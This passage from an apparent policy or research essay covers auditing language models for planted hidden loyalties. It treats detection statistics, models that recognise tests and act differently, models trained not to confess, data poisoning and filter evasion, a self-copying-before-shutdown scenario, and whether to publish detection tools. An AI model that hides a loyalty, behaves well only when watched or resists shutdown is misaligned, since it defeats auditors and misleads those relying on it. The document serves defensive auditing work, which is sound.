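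Calibrating on a small number of models gives only a rough estimate of a team's detection and false alarm rates. A team that finds 10 of 20 planted loyalties has a measured detection rate of 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If the same team flags none of 20 clean models, its false alarm rate could still be 14%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 5%, it would need to test 59 clean models without a false alarm. Few auditors will have time to build and test that many, so most will have to report a wide range.

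The choice of test models matters at least as much as their number. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some of theirs on documents describing the hidden behaviour and others on example conversations showing it. Runs using their best query tool succeeded 83% to 87% of the time on the models trained on documents, compared with 58% across the whole collection. A team that practised only on models trained on documents would badly overestimate its success rate on other models.

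The typical mistake at this stage is to keep adjusting the method until it finds everything. The detection rate then drops sharply on test models the team has never seen, so the team should freeze the method, including the rule for what counts as a hit, before the colleague hands over the last batch.

### Test behaviour against matched controls

A full sweep pairs every principal with every condition. With 200 principals, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, it takes

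$$200 \times 50 \times 20 = 200{,}000 \text{ conversations}$$

At about $3 for a long automated conversation, that costs $600,000. Single questions with the names swapped cost far less, so a sensible team would test most pairs that way and save the long conversations for the most likely pairs.

The harder problem is the number of false alarms. Suppose the team flags a pair when at least three of its 20 conversations look loyal, and 2% of innocent conversations look loyal by chance. The team will then flag slightly under 1% of innocent pairs. If that is rounded up to 1%, a clean model will produce about 100 flags among the 10,000 pairs, and some of them will look striking.

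A first flag is not enough evidence to accuse anyone, so the team retests the flagged pairs with new conversations. At 100 per pair, this adds only 10,000 conversations to the total. If the first false alarms were due to chance, and the longer test also has a 1% false alarm rate, about one innocent pair will be flagged again. If a finding rests on the same conversations that first raised the suspicion, the team probably skipped the retest.

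The flagging rule can also miss loyalties that show only occasionally. A loyalty that shows in 70% of conversations will almost always produce at least three hits in 20, but one that shows in 10% will do so only about a third of the time. The team can lower the threshold to two hits, but this will produce several times as many false alarms.

Finding nothing is weaker evidence than most people expect. If a model shows its loyalty in a share $r$ of trials, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ trials is $(1-r)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a run of zeros leaves plausible. For 30 trials,

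$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

so a team with no hits in 30 can't rule out a loyalty that shows one time in eleven. (Lamerton and Roger use a slightly different formula that gives 11%.) Turned round, the same calculation shows how many trials a team needs for a 95% chance of at least one sighting.

| Share of trials in which the loyalty shows | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3 |
| 10% | 29 |
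| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The top row is close to Lamerton and Roger's test models, which acted on their loyalty in about 70% of conversations prepared to activate it. An auditor who knew both the politician and the situation would have needed only three trials, but one who had the situation wrong could have run 3,000 and found nothing. The table's figures also apply only when a loyal answer is easy to recognize. To detect a subtler bias, such as slightly generous summaries, the team has to compare averages over thousands of answers.

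Trials that resemble each other count for less than their number suggests. When Petri goes back and tries another branch of a conversation, for example, the branches share everything that came before. If the results of $n$ related conversations have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty branches with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about seven.

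Some trials shouldn't count. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 320 automated audits of each model and gives four reasons for dropping an audit: the model recognised the test, the setup was faulty, the conversation never reached the point of decision, or the record didn't show what happened. Even so, several models scored zero on a scenario that gave them a chance to copy themselves elsewhere before a shutdown, because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. The same thing can happen in a search for loyalties if the model doesn't work out that the principal stands to gain. The team can check by asking the model, in a separate conversation, who would benefit from each possible answer. If the model can't tell, a score of zero is little evidence that it has no hidden loyalty.

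The judge model's verdicts also need checking. Lamerton and Roger compared their judge's verdicts with their own reading of 50 conversations. The judge was wrong about five, each time reporting loyalty where there was none, which is safer than missing a real one. Its refusals were rare but more worrying. It persistently failed to score 271 of 34,447 turns, and 83% of those came from the conversations designed to activate the loyalty, presumably because these were the most violent. People should therefore read every conversation the judge refuses to score, everything it flags, and a random sample of what it passes.

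### When the model recognises the test

A matched control doesn't protect against a model that detects it is being tested. Such a model can treat every name fairly during the audit, so that the comparison shows no difference, and then favor one name afterward.

Current models are good at telling tests from real conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of both. When a test and a real conversation were picked at random, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for the model before it.

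It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. But Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar result from a system card, in which misbehaviour rose moderately when researchers dampened the model's internal signal for "this is a test".

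An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty should assume the worse case, because these experiments concern habits that models picked up in training, whereas someone who plants a loyalty expects an audit and can prepare for it. Lamerton and Roger's test models, for instance, acted on their loyalty only when a conversation seemed real.

A model's own remarks aren't a reliable guide to whether it has recognized a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding of internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark, against under 1% of real conversations. In a different test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be being tested in only about 9% of transcripts. The 26% and 9% figures come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a model's not mentioning a test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognized one.

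Tests of GPT-6 Astra show how a model's awareness of testing can make a good result unreliable. OpenAI hid a tempting shortcut in a set of difficult test problems, and Astra never took it, although the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol usually had. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of those runs. Forkast reports that Apollo Research separately found awareness of testing in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. If a team had to discard that share of its trials, it would need to run about 508 to keep the 299 in the table, and those might still include trials in which the model recognized the test without saying so.

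A team can measure how recognisable its own tests are with the software that Li and colleagues have published. The real conversations in the mixture should come from the same family of models as the one under audit, because Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in scores depended on which model had written the conversation. The team can also make the tests more like real work, as Souly and colleagues did by giving models the job of a research assistant inside an AI company. A ministry could go further and put invented facts into its own report templates, then send them through ordinary staff accounts during office hours.

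With access to the model's internals, the team can weaken the model's internal signal that it is being tested, then run the tests again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an encouraging case in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. But they knew what behavior to look for because they had trained the model to show it.

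The team should report the results of obvious tests and realistic ones separately. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that a combined average can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in the two. For example, one model might favour a minister in 20% of both kinds of test, while another does so in none of the obvious tests and 40% of the realistic ones. With equal numbers of each kind, both models average 20%, but only the second behaves differently when the test is harder to recognise.

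They also work through a hypothetical example. A model misbehaves in 5% of tests, and its developer claims a rate below 10% in use. If other evidence suggests that recognition lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, then the rate in use is

$$P_{\text{use}} = P_{\text{test}} - (-0.20) = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25$$

and the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it. When a team can't build a realistic comparison at all, they recommend recording the difference as undetermined instead of assuming that it is zero.

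A team should be suspicious if a model shows a bias in realistic scenarios but not in obvious tests, or if it mentions being tested more often when a particular name comes up.

### Examine the internals, the data and the records

The people who do this work should write down their own results before they learn what the behavioural tests found. If both groups then identify the same senator, their agreement is much stronger evidence.

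*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* clearly defines the target of the internal examination as whether the model treats one entity as having special influence over its actions, compared with controls. The most common error is to mistake ordinary knowledge about a famous person for this special treatment. A reader can spot the error when a report describes the internal activity linked to the suspect but gives no figures for anyone else.

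Data searches usually fail by missing things without anyone noticing. To estimate how much a search misses, a colleague can slip 20 invented documents into the auditor's copy of the data, each slightly too kind to an imaginary official, and count how many the searchers find. If they find 12, they are catching around 60% of documents of that kind and a smaller share of anything subtler. The search should also cover all the stages of training together, because *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that material split between two stages may look harmless in each.

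Somebody may have prepared a tidy set of change records for the auditor's visit. Signs of this include a model version that has a fingerprint but no entry in the records, or a year of entries all dated last week. Interviews help here. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests asking technical staff whether they believe the company's alignment methods will stay reliable over the coming year. For an audit of hidden loyalties, a better question is who could have changed the training data without anyone reviewing it. If several engineers separately name the same person, the auditor knows where to look, but their answers don't show that the person made such a change.

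### Let a second team attack the findings

The second team should come from another organisation and start with as little information as possible. It receives the suspicious pairs unlabelled and mixed with innocent ones. It writes its own scenarios and brings its own judge models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that developers who rely heavily on models as scorers run a growing risk that the scorers will help the model they are scoring hide its faults.

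*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recommends having models from several companies check one another, because a single principal is unlikely to have compromised them all. That argument is weaker when the suspect is an intelligence service that recruits insiders at several companies.

If the second team reproduces a lean towards a minister, for example, it should then look for explanations other than a hidden loyalty to her. The model may be kinder to her because press coverage of her was favourable, because she shares a surname with someone popular, or because it favours everyone in her party. The team should test each explanation with new controls, such as an invented minister from the same party.

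A clean result needs to be challenged as much as a positive one, though it seldom is. One way is to give the first team a test model with a hidden loyalty, disguised as another version of the model under audit. If they clear it, their clean verdict on the real model loses most of its value.

When a second team fails, it is usually because it is too polite to challenge the first team's work. It reuses the same prompts and the same judge, finds nothing to correct, and delivers its report within days.

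### What a verdict is worth

How much a verdict should change anyone's mind depends on how likely a loyalty was beforehand. If $p$ is that prior probability, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{loyal} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

$$P(\text{loyal} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If 100 of 10,000 models (1%) have hidden loyalties, an audit with a 50% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would flag 50 of the loyal models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. A flagged model would therefore have a 50 in 545 chance of being loyal, or about 9%. Of the 9,455 models that pass, 50 would be loyal, or about 0.5%.

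| Prior probability | Detection rate | False alarm rate | After a clean result | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 0.1% | 48% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

The last row describes an audit that flags loyal and clean models equally often. Even if such an audit takes months and produces a thick report, its result gives no reason to change the estimated probability that the model has a hidden loyalty.

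If a second team with the same detection and false-positive rates independently flags the same model, the probability that the model has a hidden loyalty rises from 9% to about 50%. The increase will be much smaller if the two teams share prompts or judges, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

Nobody knows the right prior, and 1% is only a convenient number. A report should therefore give its detection and false alarm rates so that readers can apply their own prior. An agency that has just caught a foreign agent in the developer's training team would use one far above 1%.

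A single detection rate can also hide large differences between broad and narrow loyalties. Suppose half of all planted loyalties are broad, and the audit catches 90% of those but only 5% of the narrow ones. Its overall detection rate is then 47.5%, and a clean result still cuts the probability of a loyalty from 1% to nearly 0.6%. But about nine tenths of the remaining probability comes from narrow loyalties. Because a clean result nearly rules out a broad loyalty but barely changes the probability of a narrow one, the report should give the two detection rates separately.

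### An honest clean report

No auditor can justify saying that a model has no hidden loyalties. OpenAI came closer to the right tone on 9 September 2026, when it amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit reports follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want each finding to carry the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. For a hidden-loyalty audit, the central paragraphs might read as follows, with invented figures:

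> Between 1 March and 30 June we tested version 4.2 of the model (fingerprint in Annex A) for loyalty to 200 people, companies and states (Annex B) in 50 kinds of situation (Annex C). We found no evidence of a hidden loyalty to any of them. In blind trials of the same method, we found 20 of 40 planted loyalties: 17 of 20 broad ones and 3 of 20 narrow ones. We also wrongly flagged 2 of 40 clean models. The planted loyalties were probably cruder than one that a state or a developer would plant. We excluded 31,000 of 200,000 conversations because the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test. The model may have recognised other tests without mentioning them. This result doesn't cover people, companies, states or situations outside our lists. The developer refused us the training data from before January, so we can't comment on it. The result no longer applies if the developer changes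 the weights, the system prompt or the model's tools.

Buyers need the second paragraph most, but a developer will probably be tempted to ask for cuts to it, because buyers will learn from it that the audit would have missed most narrow loyalties.

Auditors of hidden loyalties should be ready to report an inconclusive result, and buyers shouldn't treat one as a pass. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested. *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, from gentic.news, identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and the model as Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo had seen no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but said it didn't believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

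### An honest positive report

A positive report has to keep three claims apart: that the model favours someone, that somebody planted the disposition, and that a particular person did it. Each needs more evidence than the one before. Again with invented figures, it might read:

> Version 4.2 of the model favours Minister A when it summarises critical reports. We compared 400 pairs of summaries that differed only in the minister's name. The summary about A was more favourable in 290 pairs, compared with about 200 expected from an impartial model. For 20 other ministers, the figure ranged from 182 to 219. A second team, which didn't know whom we suspected, reproduced the result with its own scenarios and judges. A's party, fame and press coverage don't explain it. The training data contains 31 documents that show an assistant softening criticism of A. Someone added them on 14 May without a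 recorded review. We think deliberate planting is the most likely explanation, but we haven't established who added the documents or why. We have no evidence that A knew.

The last sentence matters because the person who planted a loyalty may not be the one it serves. If the auditors don't have the documents, they should end the report after the second paragraph and call the finding an unexplained lean. If the second team hasn't yet reproduced the result, it is only a lead with perhaps a 9% chance of being right and shouldn't be published as a finding.

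### Who hears first

In an ordinary audit, the company learns the findings first. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and letting the company correct factual errors. This is fair. It is also practical if the suspect is an engineer or a foreign state, because the company can lock accounts and preserve records within the hour.

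When the developer or its chief executive may be the principal, the same procedure would warn the suspect. The auditor should instead first tell someone outside the company who has no stake in the answer and can secure the evidence or stop the model's use. If the company offers the model in the EU, the auditor should go to the European Commission's AI Office, which can demand the records. No US regulator has a comparable power over the weights, so in the United States the finding should go first to the buyer's own oversight office, such as a federal agency's inspector general, who can press the agency to suspend the model. But an inspector general answers to the executive branch, so if the evidence implicates the president as well as the company, the auditor should go to the congressional committees that oversee the agency.

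The second team should already hold a sealed copy of the evidence by then, so that no single organisation can lose it. Once the outside recipient has secured the records, the auditor briefs a director who doesn't answer to the chief executive. The company gets the draft only after that briefing, and has perhaps five working days to correct errors of fact. The draft should leave out the names of employees who talked to the auditor.

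The company may be able to show, for example, that the 31 documents came from a licensed news archive. The auditor should then check this and change the report. But the auditor shouldn't wait for the company's reply before warning people who are relying on the model for decisions they can't take back.

All of this has to be in the contract before the audit starts. Otherwise, an auditor who has promised to show every finding to the developer first will notice the problem with that promise only after finding something.

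## Whether detection tools should be published

Researchers who build detection tools must decide whether to keep them secret, because anyone trying to hide a loyalty from auditors can also read whatever is published to help auditors find it. Auditors face the same choice on a smaller scale when they decide whether to temporarily seal the list of suspects before an audit.

### The case for open tools

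People can use a published tool without anyone's permission. A foreign institute or university may be the best auditor of an American model because it has no tie to the president, but it would have little to work with if the only good tools belonged to American AI companies. A small country may have no testing institute, but with free software and a few weeks of a programmer's time, one of its ministries can still run a name-swapping test before buying a model. If a government kept the tools and lent them only to approved auditors, it would decide who could check models for loyalty to that government.

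Openness also lets other people repeat a result. In Lamerton and Roger's forum post about their study, direct questions never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew the politician's name. In their paper, the same technique worked in 7% to 17% of answers, depending on the model. The post used ten answers per model and the paper thirty, but luck probably doesn't explain the difference. If the paper's rates are right, all four models would score zero out of ten only about 1% of the time. The questions or the models may have changed. Outsiders can't easily check, because they have to ask for the models and the paper prints only one sample question per technique.

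Outsiders can also find mistakes in published tools. Lamerton and Roger print the instructions for the AI judge that scored their fixed techniques. The judge was told to ignore any confession that didn't name the right politician, activation condition and behaviour. A reader can see that this judge could only confirm a loyalty somebody already knew about. An auditor couldn't use the same instructions in a real investigation, because they wouldn't know those details in advance.

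### The case against

Someone who knows a test can train a model to pass it, and a published tool lets them check in private whether they have succeeded. A released test model may also help someone learn to hide a loyalty, since it gives them a working example to study.

Publishing a test can spoil it even when nobody cheats. Developers train models on text from the internet, so published questions may end up in the training data, and a later model may recognise them. Publication can also spoil test models, because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, human auditors can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Their paper lists all 14 planted behaviours, so a team that has read it can no longer use those models for a blind calibration.

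Nobody seems to have measured how much knowing the tests helps someone hide a loyalty. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought describes as a rough note, suggests that companies should perhaps restrict some details of their audits if practising against them turns out to give an attacker a very strong advantage. It proposes measuring the advantage through contests in which one team plants a loyalty and another looks for it. The organisers would freeze the auditors' methods, then give the planting team more and more help, including the chance to practise against those methods. Companies would add secrecy only if the auditors couldn't win without it.

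That puts the burden of proof in the right place, because secrecy has certain drawbacks and an uncertain benefit. Suppose the contests showed that publishing a tool cut its detection rate from 50% to 30%. If publication also raised the share of models that anyone audits from 20% to 60%, auditors would catch 18% of planted loyalties instead of 10%. Publication could instead lower the share caught if most of the extra audits were of models that nobody would bother to compromise.

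Forethought also expects this kind of secrecy to matter more as models become more capable. According to the note, query-only audits could probably catch a hidden loyalty today, but Lamerton and Roger's results suggest this is too optimistic for narrow loyalties. If query-only audits already miss those loyalties when the hider hasn't practiced against the tests, keeping the tests secret protects very little.

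Publication weakens some tests more than others. A list of interrogation questions is of little use once someone hiding a loyalty has it, because they can train the model not to confess while it still acts on the loyalty. A name-swapping test measures the behaviour itself, so a model that treats every minister alike in all the situations the test covers has no loyalty left to find there. A hidden loyalty can still escape the test if the model can tell the test from real use, or if the loyalty shows only in situations the auditor left out. AuditBench gives some support for this distinction. After Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, the investigator still reliably found behaviours that show in ordinary answers, such as flattery, just by talking to the model.

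### Which adversaries secrecy would stop

Keeping a developer's audit tools secret stops outsiders from noticing what the tools miss, but it doesn't stop an executive or engineer at the company, who probably has the tools already and may have helped write them. Insiders don't have the outside auditor's plan, however, meaning which names and situations the auditor will try and when. An auditor who suspects the developer should therefore keep the plan secret and worry much less about the software.

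*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expects several states to have covert insiders at frontier AI companies by the time AI research is automated. A state with an insider would get the detection tools whether or not they were published. A state without one would gain more from publication, because it has the staff and computers to practise evading the tools. But it could probably build a passable imitation from existing research, so publication would mostly save it time.

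A small terrorist group that can only poison public datasets can't control whether the developer uses the poisoned data or whether the data has the intended effect. A published audit tool is of limited use to a group with no control over the finished model, though details of the developer's data filters would help it. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI to give small groups better hacking skills, so these limits could change.

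Someone could also download an open-weight model, plant a narrow loyalty in it and sell it to a town council as an office assistant. In this case, publishing the tests would help the council more than the seller. The seller could practise getting the model past them, but the council has no large developer running private audits on its behalf, so without public tests it would have none at all.

Secret tests also do nothing against an attacker who can avoid the audit. Forethought suspects that frontier companies don't yet reliably prevent someone from replacing a deployed model. If so, the attacker's easiest course is to substitute an unaudited model. Fingerprints of the weights protect against that, and they work just as well when they are public.

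### Confidential data filters

Banerjee and Aarne make the most specific argument for secrecy. They argue that an attacker who doesn't understand a developer's data filters, which remove suspicious material before training, will find it harder to write material that gets through. They therefore want developers to divide the filtering work among separate teams, so that no insider knows the whole process.

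If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker has to plant about a thousand times as much to get the same amount through. That protection could largely disappear if the attacker knew how to write text that passes the filter.

The argument against publishing is stronger for filters than for audit tools. An outsider who poisons public data gets almost no feedback, and a description of the filter would give them some. A developer also can't easily undo a filtering mistake after training, whereas an auditor can run a new test on the same model.

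Still, this kind of secrecy is fragile. Banerjee and Aarne's report opens with a fictional attack in which Chinese operatives steal engineers' credentials, get into the company's systems and work out what the filters let through. They concede in a footnote that dividing up the knowledge slows the work, may make the filters worse, and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole process. That is a serious drawback in a search for hidden loyalties, because one of those people could be the person who planted the loyalty.

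So developers have a good reason to withhold filters from the public, but not from an auditor. An auditor can also test a filter without reading its code, by adding known malicious samples that the filter should catch. Banerjee and Aarne call this canary testing. If the samples get through, someone may have weakened or replaced the filter. The auditor should write the samples, because the team that runs the filter would recognise any it had written itself.

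### What to release, part by part

A detection tool has several parts, and researchers can publish some without the others.

| Part | What auditors gain from publication | What a hider gains | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Anyone can use, criticise and improve it | Little, because the idea is usually easy to guess | Publish |
| Code | Months of saved work, and more people to find mistakes | A way to rehearse in private | Publish, without the scenarios for coming audits |
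| Test questions | Others can repeat the exact test | A lot if they ask for a confession, less if they test behaviour | Publish samples now and the rest after use |
| Thresholds | Buyers learn how strong a loyalty could go unnoticed | The same information | Seal before the audit, publish in the report |
| Test models | Calibration, and fair comparison of tools | A working example to study | Publish harmless ones, keep others for blind trials |
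| Training recipes | Fresh test models, and a way to judge how realistic they are | The most direct help of anything here | Share with a few trusted builders |

Deciding whether to publish a detection threshold is difficult because both the buyer and anyone hiding a loyalty want to know it. The auditor can give an outsider a fingerprint of the threshold before testing, as with the list of principals, and reveal the number in the report. The next audit can use a different threshold.

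Some test models would be dangerous to release publicly, regardless of what people could learn from them. Lamerton and Roger's, for example, encourage political violence. AuditBench mostly avoids this problem because its models play an invented assistant, PRISM-4, from an invented company, and many of the planted behaviours are mild, such as growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Researchers could also make test models loyal to an invented senator, so that nobody could use them to help a real one. These test models would be less realistic, though, because a model already has a lot of information about any real senator.

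Researchers disagree most about whether to publish training recipes. When a summary of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* appeared online, a reader objected that this seemed like "a very dual use technology". One author agreed, but thought good test models were arguably necessary because defences need to mature before real attacks happen. The author suggested building the models and publishing what researchers learn from them, but not the methods used to make them.

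That is a reasonable default, but it leaves readers unable to tell what a detection rate means. In AuditBench, the rates depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The builders could publish a general description of the training, such as whether they had trained the model to resist questioning, and let an independent laboratory check the details in confidence.

Parts of the recipes for building models with narrow loyalties are already public, so it is too late to keep every recipe secret. But according to the agenda, it is an open question whether anyone can build a test model with a broad loyalty using current methods. If someone succeeds, the case for withholding that recipe will be much stronger than for anything published so far.

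### What the toolmakers did

Anthropic published the code and ready-made scenarios for Petri, which it announced as a tool "to accelerate AI safety research". Anyone can read the scenarios, so auditors who distrust the developer have a further reason to write new ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues released the most, giving anyone access to AuditBench's models, their training data, the software that produced them, the investigator and the scoring system. They want auditing to become a "quantitative, iterative science", which requires experiments that others can repeat. But the release includes the software for planting behaviours and making models less willing to admit them, which is the part that someone hiding a loyalty would most want. They don't discuss that risk in the paper's main text. The release still looks defensible, because most of the behaviours are mild and the training techniques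 were already known. A similar release for a broad loyalty would need an explicit justification.

Lamerton and Roger were more cautious, but not consistently so. In their paper, they call the politician "A" and remove identifying and harmful terms from the sample conversations. They offer more details of the training data on request and invite researchers who want to study the models' internals to get in touch. They don't explain why they chose this arrangement. But their forum post names a politician in its sample conversations, and their paper includes the training settings and a general description of the training data. So anyone can read part of the training method, while an auditor who wants to practise on the models has to ask. This is nearly the reverse of what the agenda's author proposed. The harm is probably small because the settings are ordinary, but auditors would have gained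 more from the models than from the settings.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) sets a different limit on what to release. Its authors consider the accompanying datasets too narrow to be dangerous, but say they won't publicly release any model with a high risk of misuse. The checklist they were answering recommends safeguards for dual-use models, such as usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. A safety filter makes little sense for a test model because it could block the behaviour that auditors need to practise finding.

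### Ways to keep part of a test secret

The simplest option is a **hidden test set**, a set of questions that the auditor writes and doesn't publish. But unless the auditor runs the model on an isolated machine, a question is reliably secret only the first time it is used. If an auditor has 2,000 questions and retires the 200 used in each audit, they will last for ten audits. Outsiders also can't judge the quality of hidden questions, so a second auditor should hold a copy and review them.

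**Random selection** lets the auditor publish a large pool of scenarios and keep only the draw secret. Suppose a hider has prepared the model for a share $s$ of the pool, and the loyalty shows in a share $r$ of trials on the remaining scenarios. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random trials is

$$1 - \bigl(1 - (1-s)\,r\bigr)^n$$

Even if the hider has prepared for 90% of the pool, and the loyalty shows in only 10% of trials on the rest, 299 trials would have about a 95% chance of revealing it. The formula assumes that preparing for one scenario doesn't help with another. In practice it probably helps somewhat, so the auditor should include kinds of scenarios that aren't in the pool.

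Forethought suggests giving defenders the advantage of moving last. In an audit, the auditor would record the fingerprint of the weights before drawing the scenarios or writing new ones. Someone hiding a loyalty can't have prepared the model for a scenario written after the weights were fixed, although they may have prepared it for similar ones. The auditor can then publish everything with the report, but has to draw again if the developer changes the weights. If the developer also has to keep copies of its old models, auditors can test them again years later with better tools.

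With **rotation**, the auditor replaces part of the test every year and publishes the retired part so others can check past results. Replacing the whole test each year would protect it best, but nobody could then compare this year's model with last year's. If the auditor replaces a third each year, two thirds of the questions carry over from one audit to the next, and no question is used for more than three years.

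**Vetted access** means checking who is asking before handing anything over. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues for a similar check when people ask AI models about dangerous subjects. The same question about a virus can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks, so the paper wants the system to check the user's authorisation instead of relying on the wording. Audit tools pose the same problem, since a test scenario about a minister reads the same whoever has it. But the proposal checks authorisation each time the model is about to answer, which is impossible with software that someone has already downloaded. The owner of a test model could keep it on a server and check every user, but then auditors who need the weights couldn't do their work.

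Vetting also gives power to whoever does it. Banerjee and Aarne want the US Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where frontier developers and national security agencies share information about threats. The centre would be a good place to circulate warnings about foreign attacks but a poor gatekeeper for audit tools, because it would bring together the developers and the executive branch, two of the main suspects, and might leave out the people best placed to check them. A panel of auditors with opposed interests would be better, provided it publishes its refusals. Even a good panel will sometimes approve a researcher who secretly works for a foreign state, so vetting suits recipes and dangerous test models, which few people need, but it is too much trouble for ordinary code.

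**Delayed release** keeps a test secret while auditors are using it and lets the public check it afterwards. The delay should end automatically, perhaps after a year, because researchers can always find a reason to extend it. A delay offers less protection when agencies are still using models that passed the old test, so auditors should retest those models before the release date.

### Lessons from ciphers and software flaws

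In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Engineers now apply this idea to secure systems in general. For an audit, it suggests publishing the method and code and keeping secret only the specific names and scenarios used, which are easy to replace if they leak.

The comparison with ciphers fails because an auditor's secret is much easier to guess. A modern cipher has so many possible keys that an attacker who knows the design still can't practically try them all. An auditor has perhaps a few hundred plausible principals to test for, and a patient hider could prepare for every one. Ciphers also earn trust by surviving years of public attack, while methods for finding narrow loyalties often fail even when no hider has prepared for them. Keeping a weak test secret can still help,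 but an auditor who relies on secrecy should tell the buyer that the result depends on the hider not knowing the test.

Auditors could also borrow the software industry's custom for disclosing security flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately, often allows it 90 days to fix the problem, and then publishes. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, and users eventually learn that they were at risk.

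A researcher who finds a flaw in an audit tool perhaps should not tell the model's developer, since the developer may be the one hiding a loyalty. There may also be no fix ready at the end of the 90-day disclosure period. A programmer can often repair a software flaw within weeks, but repairing a detection method could take years of research, and agencies would meanwhile go on using models that passed the broken test.

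The agenda calls for "responsible disclosure standards" for test models. Such standards should also cover the discovery of a way to beat a test. The researcher would first tell the tool's maintainers and the auditors who use it, who would then have a fixed period to retest the most important models by other means. After that, the researcher would publish that the test is unreliable and list the results that found no hidden loyalty and depended on it, but would not publish the way to beat it. The announcement would lead some people who hide loyalties in models to look for the weakness. Saying nothing would be worse, because buyers would keep trusting a test that at least one person already knows how to beat.
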